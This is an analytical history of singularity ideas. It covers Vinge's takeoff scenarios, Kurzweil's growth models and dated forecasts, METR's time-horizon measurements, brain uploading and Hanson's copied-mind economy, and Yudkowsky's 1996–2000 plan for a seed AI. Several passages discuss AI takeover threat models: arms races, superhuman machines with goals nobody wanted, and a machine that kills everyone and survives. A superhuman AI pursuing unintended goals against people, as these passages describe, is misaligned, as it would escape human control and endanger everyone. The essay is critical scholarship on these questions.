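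Vinge found many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one, which he compared to a natural disaster. He thought a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of an arms race. In 1998 he had described two states racing to build superhuman intelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. They spy on each other with increasingly good technology until, in the final hours, both take enormous risks. He thought such a race could cause extinction.

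Vinge still considered a hard takeoff likely. In a later essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he gave two reasons: how fast malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread, and the rise of humankind as the most recent change of similar size. The worm is weak evidence because it copied itself quickly but did not become more intelligent. The rise of humankind was sudden only by the standards of evolution.

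In 2005 Vinge presented amplification as a way to try for a soft takeoff. He said it might not slow the transition but could help researchers keep up with events, and the internet would let large numbers of thoughtful people offer advice. His friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", whereas machines designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge accepted the objection. In response, he suggested that governments encourage public research on amplification, since nobody could ban secret military research on it, and that as many people as possible share the benefits, because humanity as a whole is already wiser than any one person.

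By 2010 Vinge was saying that extreme amplification could happen gradually, but would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly. This makes his plan partly circular, because amplification was supposed to help make the transition gradual, yet is safe only if it is gradual. Sharing amplification widely might slow it down, since millions of people take time to adopt a new technology, but a secret military programme would not have to wait for them.

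## Kurzweil: accelerating change and dated forecasts

Vinge hoped for a gradual transition but could not tell how fast it would go, whereas Ray Kurzweil thought he could work out the speed from a graph. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that even experts underestimate future change because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He defined the singularity as technological change "so rapid and so profound" that it breaks the continuity of human history. The break is only apparent, because growth rates become enormous but stay finite.

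Kurzweil also had to reject Vinge's event horizon, because dating future events requires foreseeing them. He admitted that in the 1980s he had found it hard to see past the arrival of machines smarter than people. But after thinking about it for twenty years, he believed people could reason abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about what comes afterwards.

### The law and its model

The law of accelerating returns combines two feedback loops. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better methods for the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. A process that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more resources, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil counted both biology and technology as evolutionary processes, so he saw a single acceleration from the first cells to the World Wide Web.

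His model covers only computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = C₂V. Writing k for C₁C₂, we get

dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀e^(kt).

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computation grow exponentially as well, N = e^(gt), so that dW/dt = kNW and

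W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

Kurzweil calls this a double exponential because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His printed algebra has an error at this step, so his final formula simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly. The correct solution is a double exponential, as he claimed.

Unlike Moravec's curve, which becomes infinite on a definite day, Kurzweil's is finite at every date. No point on it stands out as the singularity, so Kurzweil had to choose a date on other grounds.

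Kurzweil fitted his curve to 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. He estimated the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second per connection. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys one human brain's worth of computing around 2023 and ten billion brains' worth around 2049.

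He pointed out that a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by only about six years. Errors in the doubling time matter much more. In 2000 the fitted curve was about 23 doublings short of that estimate, a gap that would take 23 years to close at one doubling a year and 46 at one every two years.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If we count each decade at its closing rate, the total is

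10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

If the rate rises continuously, the total is smaller:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2)(2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil seems to have applied each decade's closing rate of progress to the whole decade. He also wrote that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. This method gives exactly that result, with 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. With continuous growth, it would take about 30 years.

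The choice between 20,500 and 14,800 years of progress matters less than the lack of a unit for measuring progress. By Kurzweil's count, the world has made a century's worth of progress since 2001, but nobody can check this without knowing how much progress counts as one year's worth. Counting inventions doesn't help unless we can compare their value, for example by saying how many improvements in batteries equal one vaccine.

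The essay states one version of the claim in terms of economic growth, which economists measure. Kurzweil ridiculed the planners of American social security for assuming that the economy would grow by 3.5 per cent a year for fifty years, and expected its underlying growth rate to double about every decade. Starting from 3.5 per cent in 2000, growth should have reached 14 per cent by 2020. The American economy has averaged about two per cent a year since then. Kurzweil has argued that official statistics miss much of the value of information technology, which is true of free services such as web search. But the statistics would have to understate growth by more than ten percentage points every year for this forecast to be correct.

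### Data points and S-curves

Kurzweil's longest trends depend on lists of milestones, such as the Cambrian explosion, the first humans, the wheel and the web. People know the recent past in more detail, so their lists tend to include more events from it. If a historian lists events from 16,000 years ago, 8,000 years ago, 4,000 years ago and so on, change will appear to speed up towards the historian's own day, whether that is 1700 or 2000. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists that others had compiled. This guards against his own bias but not against one that all the compilers shared.

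The computing data are much better, because every machine has a price and a speed. But for 2000 onwards, Kurzweil switched to counting the simpler calculations of neural networks, which he estimated cost no more than a hundredth as much as conventional ones. By his own conversion, this switch makes the later dates about six years earlier.

Other critics doubt that the curves will keep rising. In a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, Diplomatic Courier objects that such trends may reach an upper limit or stall. Kurzweil has agreed since 2001 that any single technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. Integrated circuits were the fifth kind of computing hardware, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. This is a good answer to the claim that the end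 of Moore's law must end progress in computing, but four replacements are a small sample and don't show that the next one must arrive on time.

Daniel Smith, in a Times of Israel blog, names Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves among the critics. In 2011 they argued that a "complexity brake" slows research on intelligence, because each advance in understanding the brain reveals more to explain. Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains a partial answer. The genome holds only about 100 million bytes of non-redundant information about the brain's initial design, which limits how complex that design can be. But a compact design can still be very hard to understand, and Kurzweil thought that experience makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as that initial design.

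### The dates and their record

Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. A threshold of a million or a trillion would have fit his definition equally well but given a different date.

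Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, but his case for them had changed. In a Science Friday interview that year, he cited 81 years of growth in computing that forms a straight line on a logarithmic graph. A straight line on such a graph means ordinary exponential growth, whereas in 2001 he had stressed that the line curved upwards. The law had also become narrower. A Cato Institute review presents it as a claim that information technologies get exponentially better and cheaper, while the 2001 essay applied it to all technology and to life itself.

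Kurzweil also changed his definition. In 2001 he defined the singularity mainly by the speed of technological change. His 2024 book, in a passage that Smith quotes, defines it mainly by the "millions-fold" growth of human minds. Since the date stayed at 2045, the definition probably did not determine the date.

Kurzweil rated his own forecasts 86 per cent accurate in 2010, but some independent estimates are much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Such scores depend heavily on who judges the forecasts and how generously. His forecast for computing hardware is easier to check. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card of late 2022, cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was nearly 400 times as many calculations per second per dollar. Even counting the card's fastest low-precision arithmetic, his forecast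 was more than ten times too high.

Kurzweil predicted what computers would be able to do more accurately than how engineers would build those abilities. He expected machines to understand written documents by the 2010s and then to read all the world's literature, which roughly describes how companies train language models, though his date was a few years early. But he thought the best route to intelligent software was to copy the brain, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to scan it from inside by about 2030. Engineers have built capable AI without such robots, which still do not exist.

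### One technology at a time

Someone who accepts Kurzweil's definition would naturally extend the trends, estimate when each technology will arrive, and prepare for each in turn. Kurzweil approached danger the same way. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* that researchers should give up the most dangerous fields. Kurzweil defended Joy's view that the technologies were feasible, but thought a broad ban would drive research underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He also thought that any company or nation that gave up technological progress would ruin itself economically.

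He wanted "fine grained" relinquishment instead, in which researchers give up particular designs. His main example was the Foresight Institute's proposal that nanotechnologists should not build devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a "broadcast architecture", in which a self-copying device must get its instructions from a secure central server, so the server's operators can stop the copying by withholding them. He also wanted regulation, computer-assisted surveillance and defences specific to each technology.

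Kurzweil took comfort from computer viruses because the damage they had caused was far smaller than the benefits of the networks they infected. He expected people to respond more seriously to self-copying devices that could kill, and they probably would. But defences against computer viruses improved through repeated failures, and people may not get a second attempt against something that can kill on a large scale.

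In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil worries about engineered pathogens, runaway nanobots and "spy" nanobots that could influence people's thoughts. He does not treat the goals of a superhuman machine as a separate problem, although he writes that progress will "literally get out of our control". He expects superhuman minds to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who remain biological, because the new intelligence will derive from human brains and partly consist of enhanced people. This reassurance does not follow from accelerating change, because a curve of computing prices does not show what a machine will try to do. It is also weaker if engineers build AI without copying brains.

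Kurzweil briefly discussed Yudkowsky's work on AI goals in his 2005 book. He concluded that no absolute protection against advanced AI was possible and put his hope in open markets, where people could accept or reject each small step. He later gave more attention to AI as a danger. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) warned that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also help someone carry one out.

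### From a law to a measured trend

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took up Kurzweil's picture in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*). The vocabulary comes from the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools, but the argument is closer to accelerating change. Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" (quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT is already more powerful than any human who has ever lived*). He expected AI to improve research, leading to better AI and robots. These would build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI.

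Unlike Kurzweil, Altman proposed solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Thezvi still found Altman's essay too reassuring, because he thought things would go badly by default. Gradual progress does not settle that disagreement, since AI could improve gradually and still end up with goals nobody wanted.

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures one part of this progress. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time professionals on mostly software tasks and then run each AI system on the same tasks six times. For each system they fit the curve

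log[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). OpenAI's GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5 about two hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

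Kurzweil's computing curve also consisted of measurements, which were better than METR's in one respect. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that Moore's law tracks a physical quantity, whereas METR's trend tracks a statistical estimate. But METR claims much less than Kurzweil did. It defines a unit, names the tasks and offers no law under which the trend must continue. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so its method could have shown slow growth or none. It also compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best.

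METR's unit also has problems. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time is also more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

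Extending the trend is riskier. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, which at the current pace would happen in the autumn of 2028. That forecast assumes, as Kurzweil's did, that the curve continues, and also that success on checkable tasks carries over to other work. In METR's November tests, AI systems designed evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with companies' internal data at 80 per cent reliability and found the extrapolations 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam derived those extrapolations from a separate index of AI capability, so the gap does not refute METR's results on its own tasks,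 but it is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job.

People have also drawn very different conclusions from these curves. Kurzweil used his to argue that giving up whole fields of research would be futile. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's graph helped start a campaign to slow AI development, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders have supported.

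## Uploading and merging with machines

Kurzweil worried little about the goals of superhuman machines because he expected people to become part of them. The roboticist Moravec had described a similar future in *Mind Children* (1988). He mostly wanted to avoid being left behind by the machines, but later writers treated merging as a reason to think uploading was safe. If the first superintelligences are copies or extensions of people, they start out with human values, so nobody has to specify values for a foreign mind.

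In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world in which the human race would find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not consider this a disaster, but it bothered him that people alive at the time might take no part. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". His answer was uploading, which means copying a person's brain into a computer in enough detail for the mind to run there. He imagined a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient:

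1. The surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and records the signals passing between the neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and adjusts it until its output matches that of the real tissue.
3. The patient presses a button that lets the program take over from the layer, and releases it to compare the two.
4. Once the patient is satisfied that nothing changes, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and moves down to the next.

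At the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs in a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body. The button test would reveal a sudden loss of sight or speech, but patients might not notice a slight change in their conscience or affections, especially if they rely on the altered part of the brain to make the comparison.

Moravec also estimated how much computing power a mind needs. He calculated that matching the work of the retina would take about a billion computer instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 and got 10^13 instructions per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

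### Research for people who hoped to upload

People who wanted to become superintelligent themselves had to live until the technology arrived, get their minds out of their brains, and decide whether the result would still be them. So they had reasons to support life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), brain scanning, brain interfaces and the philosophy of personal identity. The Extropians discussed all of these. Between 1992 and 1994, their magazine, *Extropy*, published articles on uploading by David Justin Ross, Ralph Merkle, Moravec and Hanson. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if researchers could more easily get legal permission to dissect and experiment on the patients' brains.

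In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec defended "pattern identity", the view that a person is a pattern and a process, whatever material carries them. He compared a person to a sentence, which remains one message however many copies a printer makes. If a machine makes two copies of someone and immediately destroys one, then on Moravec's view nobody has died, because the other copy can still do everything the destroyed one might have done. But if the copies first live separately for a year, he would count destroying either as murder. This will not persuade people who think their survival depends on their own body. The view also implies that a large enough change to the pattern ends the person, which matters once uploads can edit themselves.

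Kurzweil brought the idea of merging with machines to a wider audience. When he spoke at the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology conference, a graduate student called his prediction "the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history", according to a press account the institute shared. Most of the audience seemed unalarmed.

Moravec's belief in merging does not seem to have shaped his own research. His laboratory built robots that mapped their surroundings with sonar and television cameras, and he thought robotics was the fastest way to solve the hardest problems in AI. He hoped people could merge with the machines once others had built them.

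### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, treated uploading as an engineering problem. Their roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They distinguished a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Emulating a brain would take three stages:

- *Scanning.* Technicians chemically fix a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them through microscopes. Workshop participants thought the images would need to resolve details of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. This method destroys the brain.
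- *Translation.* Software corrects distortions in the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, identifies the types of cell and the synapses that connect them, and estimates how each part behaves. The result is a database of the brain's parts.
- *Simulation.* A computer updates the state of every part from moment to moment, and exchanges signals with a simulated body in a simulated environment.

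Uploading a brain requires knowing how its small parts respond to one another, but not how the brain produces intelligence or morality. Hanson compared the process to moving a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. The main attraction of uploading as a safety strategy is that a person's values would transfer with everything else, without anyone needing to understand how the brain produces them.

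The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that details below some level don't matter. A programmer can emulate an old computer, for example, by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents in its chips. If the brain has no such level, emulation will not work. They listed eleven possible levels, and most workshop participants expected the right one to be between levels 4 and 6. The table gives the requirements for a human brain at some of these levels. The dates are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough processing power, first on the trend for supercomputers and then on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

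| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within neurons | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |
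| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 |

The processing figure for level 4 appears to contain an error. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 connections, ten operations for each, and a thousand updates per second, which comes to 10^19 operations per second. Correcting the error would delay the dates by four to six years. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. On the slower trend, this is true only for a project that spends $1 billion, which they estimated would move the date from 2068 to 2049.

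These dates cover only the computers. Sandberg and Bostrom could extend Moore's law, but they had no similar trend for scanning whole brains or interpreting the images. They acknowledged that the technologies specific to emulation were the hardest to forecast, because few people worked on them and commercial demand was low.

Moravec's 10^13 is an estimate of the computing power needed to do what a brain does with efficient programs, while copying a brain at level 4 of the table takes about a million times more. Moravec expected computers to improve a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate the hardware for human-level AI would arrive forty years before the hardware for an upload. This is a problem for anyone who wants uploads to come first, though AI could still come second if the software proved difficult enough, as Hanson assumed.

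Sandberg and Bostrom gave several reasons for studying emulation, including neuroscience, the economic effects of copyable minds, personal back-up copies and tests of philosophical ideas, but they did not present it as a way to make AI safe. The workshop deliberately left out ethics and social consequences.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson had considered the social consequences in 1994. He thought the most important fact about uploads was that people could copy them. A copy would already have the original's training, so it could start work immediately. Suppose a copy needs an income of m to find life worth living, and must borrow c at interest rate r to pay for its computer and body. If the original cares only about whether the copy's life is worth living, it will agree to copying as long as the wage w satisfies

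w ≥ m + rc.

Each new copy competes for work and lowers the wage w, so copying continues until w falls to m + rc. The value of m varies between uploads, and the lowest one determines the wage. In Hanson's example, copies of a single contract lawyer who is willing to work for very little could make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

This process also changes which values are common. Hanson expected the population to fill with people who value life even when it is hard or short. They would give up pleasures that do not make them more productive, and might treat the deletion of a recent copy like forgetting a drunken party. If an upload and all its copies copied themselves once a month, there would be a million of them in 20 months, while someone who refused to copy would still be a single person. Human values could therefore change a great deal even if every copy were perfect and nobody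 edited their mind.

Hanson did not think this was a reason to prevent uploading. Total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares, land and other capital could become richer even as their wages fell. He advised readers to diversify their investments. He also thought that delaying uploads would make the transition more sudden and unequal, because cheaper and faster computers would give the first few uploads a bigger advantage over everyone else.

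He later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, in which the economy doubles in less than a month. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said that most emulated people would be copies of the best few hundred humans, typically running at 1,000 times human speed. Most would last only a few hours before they ended or retired. All biological humans would have to retire. In the book, Hanson defended near-subsistence wages by pointing out that almost everyone earned them until a few hundred years ago. A critic at Econlib (2016) replied that this would not comfort a parent whose child was going to earn so little. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) identified a more basic uncertainty in Hanson's assumption that intelligence is too hard to understand for AI to arrive before emulations. That assumption now looks much weaker, because AI has advanced quickly since 2016 and nobody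 has emulated a human brain.

### Chalmers's four options

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers listed four options for people in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He argued for integration mainly by rejecting the others. Isolation would cut people off from progress. Inferiority might be unworkable because the machines would think so much faster, and it would threaten to make human lives less significant. Under integration, people would become superintelligent themselves through enhancement or uploading. Chalmers thought they would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually to keep up.

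He also recommended building "human-based AI" first if possible, because emulated people would probably have the same basic values as the people they came from. Those values are imperfect, but in ways we understand well. He thought this route might not come first, and in that case he wanted designers to give other AI systems values friendly to humans.

Integration therefore has two roles in his argument. If people upload before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, uploading might keep the future in human hands. If the machine comes first, people can join it only if it lets them, perhaps because its designers made it value human enhancement. In that case, someone must already have solved the problem of the machine's values.

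Chalmers thought an accurate upload would be conscious. He asked what would happen if surgeons replaced a brain one small part at a time with electronic parts that behaved identically. It is hard to believe that replacing a single tiny part could make consciousness vanish. If it instead faded slowly, people would lose most of their experience while sincerely saying that nothing had changed. He concluded that consciousness would most likely remain.

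The argument assumes that the replacement parts work perfectly. It also has little to do with safety, since an unconscious copy that behaved exactly like a kind person would be just as safe for everyone else. Consciousness does matter for whether uploading is a form of survival. If copies are unconscious, a world of well-behaved uploads might contain no conscious beings.

### Would uploads keep human values?

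A copy has to be very accurate to keep the original's values. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An incomplete brain copy might similarly behave well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as a copy of a particular person if its activity resembles that person's brain more than any other brain. A copy could pass this test and still lack some of the original's self-restraint.

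Their roadmap offers a partial answer, because researchers would emulate worms, insects, mice and larger mammals before people. They could train an animal, scan it and check whether the copy remembered its training. This would catch many errors, but animal tests could not show whether a copy of a person would keep its promises.

Uploads might also change themselves. Moravec expected them to start by making themselves less easily bored, since a mind running a thousand times faster would have much more time to fill. They would then expand their memories and exchange skills, until most of their memories came from others. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) added that uploads would compete with AIs. An upload with a simulated body would be like someone in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins, so it would feel pressure to remove the body and then replace its inner thought processes with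 programs bought from AIs. Moravec wrote that the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Filiss, in *Uploading*, quoted this against him with good reason, because the person who uploaded would not have survived by Moravec's own standard of pattern identity.

Some Extropians saw changing human drives as an opportunity. The computer scientist Nick Szabo wanted people to work out which departures from their inherited goals were useful and then transform themselves accordingly. Someone with this aim would not want uploading to preserve human values unchanged.

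In reply to the worry about editing, Hanson argued that if people understand so little about the brain that they have to copy it, they will also struggle to redesign it. But this protection is temporary, and it does not prevent the selection among copies that he described.

Brain research could also produce a brain-like AI before it produces an upload. Sandberg and Bostrom listed brain-inspired engineering, based on partial results, among the benefits of their programme, but it may be a drawback for safety. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that a brain-like AI could be even less safe than an emulation, because it might lack the safeguards of an exact copy. Defenders of brain-like AI answer that we could anticipate its dangers better than those of other designs, because we know a lot about human drives. This is true only if engineers reproduce those drives as well as human abilities.

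Even a perfect copy of a person might be dangerous. People start wars and abuse power, and an upload could think a thousand times faster than a person and be copied millions of times. The literature review reports a 2017 proposal by Eth to emulate particularly moral people. This would help, but somebody would have to choose them, and good behaviour in an ordinary life is limited evidence of how someone would use so much power.

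Hanson thought uploads would be peaceful if society treated them as full members. He argued that short people do not kill all the tall people because they have tall friends and because another group, such as blond people, might be next. Uploads would have a similar reason to respect property and law, since they would depend on the same rules to protect them from one another. But this argument is less reassuring if uploads no longer need biological people and can agree on a rule that excludes them.

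### Merging with machines in 2025 and 2026

Brain emulation has advanced since 2008, but researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neuroscientists can now record about a hundred times as much neural data as in 2008 and have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the human brain's roughly 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion just for people to check the map of a mouse brain.

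Brain emulation is now limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of processing power. No method can record every spike from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with 302 neurons. Most wiring maps also lack the molecular details that determine how strongly neurons affect each other. Researchers have modelled some of the worm's behaviours and run highly simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away".

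People still cite safety as one reason for this work. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that AI with a human-like architecture might be easier to align, though they put scientific understanding and medical testing first. The idea of uploading also still comes up socially among people who build AI. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told his guests, all AI workers, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically.

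Companies that make brain interfaces have a more direct connection to AI safety. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 and has described its long-term purpose as merging people with AI so that people can keep up. Altman wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best outcome for humanity, and he later co-founded another interface company, Merge Labs. So far, implants have mainly helped people with paralysis control computers.

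A faster connection would let people follow an AI's work more closely, but it would not give the AI human goals. It might also make people easier to manipulate. Moravec noted that neurons switch fewer than a thousand times per second, while computer components switch billions of times. If the machine did almost all the thinking in a merged mind, the result would depend mostly on the machine's goals.

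Merging became marginal in alignment work largely because AI advanced faster than the technology for merging. Yudkowsky had already chosen AI over human enhancement because he thought it would be quicker. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) described brain simulation as a possible path to powerful AI that safety researchers had given little attention. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Brain emulation also offers little help to a company that has to make its next language model safe.

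Some neuroscientists now propose copying particular human traits instead of whole minds. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) suggests training AI on brain recordings, learning what the brain rewards, and using methods from neuroscience to examine AI systems. It says detailed brain simulation is probably many years away and warns that a complete copy would reproduce human flaws. Copying selected traits could improve AI systems sooner, but it gives up the main advantage of uploading, because researchers must again decide which human values and abilities to copy.

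## The Singularity Institute's first plan, 1996 to 2000: speed

In August 1999 Yudkowsky called uploading "pretty much a waste of time", because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology long before anyone could copy a brain. He wanted to build a machine mind first. The ambition came from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing one of Vinge's books from a library and reading about a point in history where "extrapolation breaks down". He decided at once that Vinge was right and that he had found his life's work.

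A few months later he published a web page, "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced it on 18 November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, as an attempt to emphasize the incomprehensibility of beings smarter than people. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The page's opening lines, which Papworth quoted in *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, start from the doubling of computer speed every two years. Yudkowsky reinterpreted this as a doubling for every two years of research. Suppose AIs as capable as people take over the research. Their speed doubles after two years, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the work after that in six months. The total time is

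2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Moravec's model rests on the same assumption, but in it each small gain in speed helps immediately, so it reaches infinity in 2.9 years. Both models leave out everything that faster thinking does not speed up, such as building a chip factory. Yudkowsky's numbers gave a date of 2021, and he added that he would "like to do it sooner".

Yudkowsky wanted to hurry towards minds that people could not understand because he expected those minds to be good. In 1998 he recalled having been sure that "the Powers will be ethical" ("Powers" are superhuman minds in Vinge's fiction) and that he would survive to become one himself. He had not yet settled on AI as the only route, and the 1996 announcement also introduced a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with existing technology.

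### Singularitarians as activists

"Singularitarian" originally meant someone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined it as someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". He rated commitment at 25 per cent for people who helped when an opportunity came up, 50 per cent for those who looked for opportunities, and 80 per cent for those who planned and created them.

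A Singularitarian also had to be willing to share the outcome. Someone who wanted a singularity in order to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind did not qualify. Singularitarians had to treat another group's success as their own, so they had no reason to race one another. Vinge had worried about two states racing to build superhuman intelligence, whereas Yudkowsky's race was against a different technology.

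In the same text he wrote that beliefs about the singularity "shouldn't make such a large difference to our actions". He thought someone who expected fast economic growth to end poverty should divide their efforts about the same way as someone who expected computers to replace the planet, or someone who thought the future was unknowable. He admitted that in practice people's visions of the singularity did affect their actions.

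His claim is plausible only if every version of the singularity is good and the same work brings all of them closer. But Kurzweil expected a long acceleration and prepared for one technology at a time, while someone who expected a machine takeover would want to slow down. The surviving text is a revision from April 2001, so some of its wording may date from after January 2000.

### The plan

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a detailed programme with a target date of 2010 (Yudkowsky, 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*). The programme, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), kept Vinge's definition of the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, but also defined it as a goal. Success meant that at least one "transhuman", a being smarter than any person, existed and was powerful enough to avert disaster and decide what came next. Failure meant any event that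 sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System.

This definition of success requires the transhuman to be powerful but not to have any particular goals. If a machine killed everyone and survived, this would not meet the definition of failure, because the machine would be intelligent life. Yudkowsky wrote that most Singularitarians wanted to share the future with as much of humanity as possible, and that a war with billions of deaths would probably be a partial failure. But he treated the survival of intelligence as more basic than the survival of people.

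He planned to reach the goal in five main stages:

1. Volunteers write Aicore, an open-source AI framework, and Flare, a programming language that makes it easy to attach notes to programs that other programs can use.
2. Companies adopt the tools to write and debug software more cheaply, and an AI industry grows up around them.
3. The AI learns to translate and improve any program, including its own.
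4. A central research project turns the best version into Elisson, a seed AI that can redesign itself.
5. The project runs Elisson on a rented supercomputer if its own machines are too slow.

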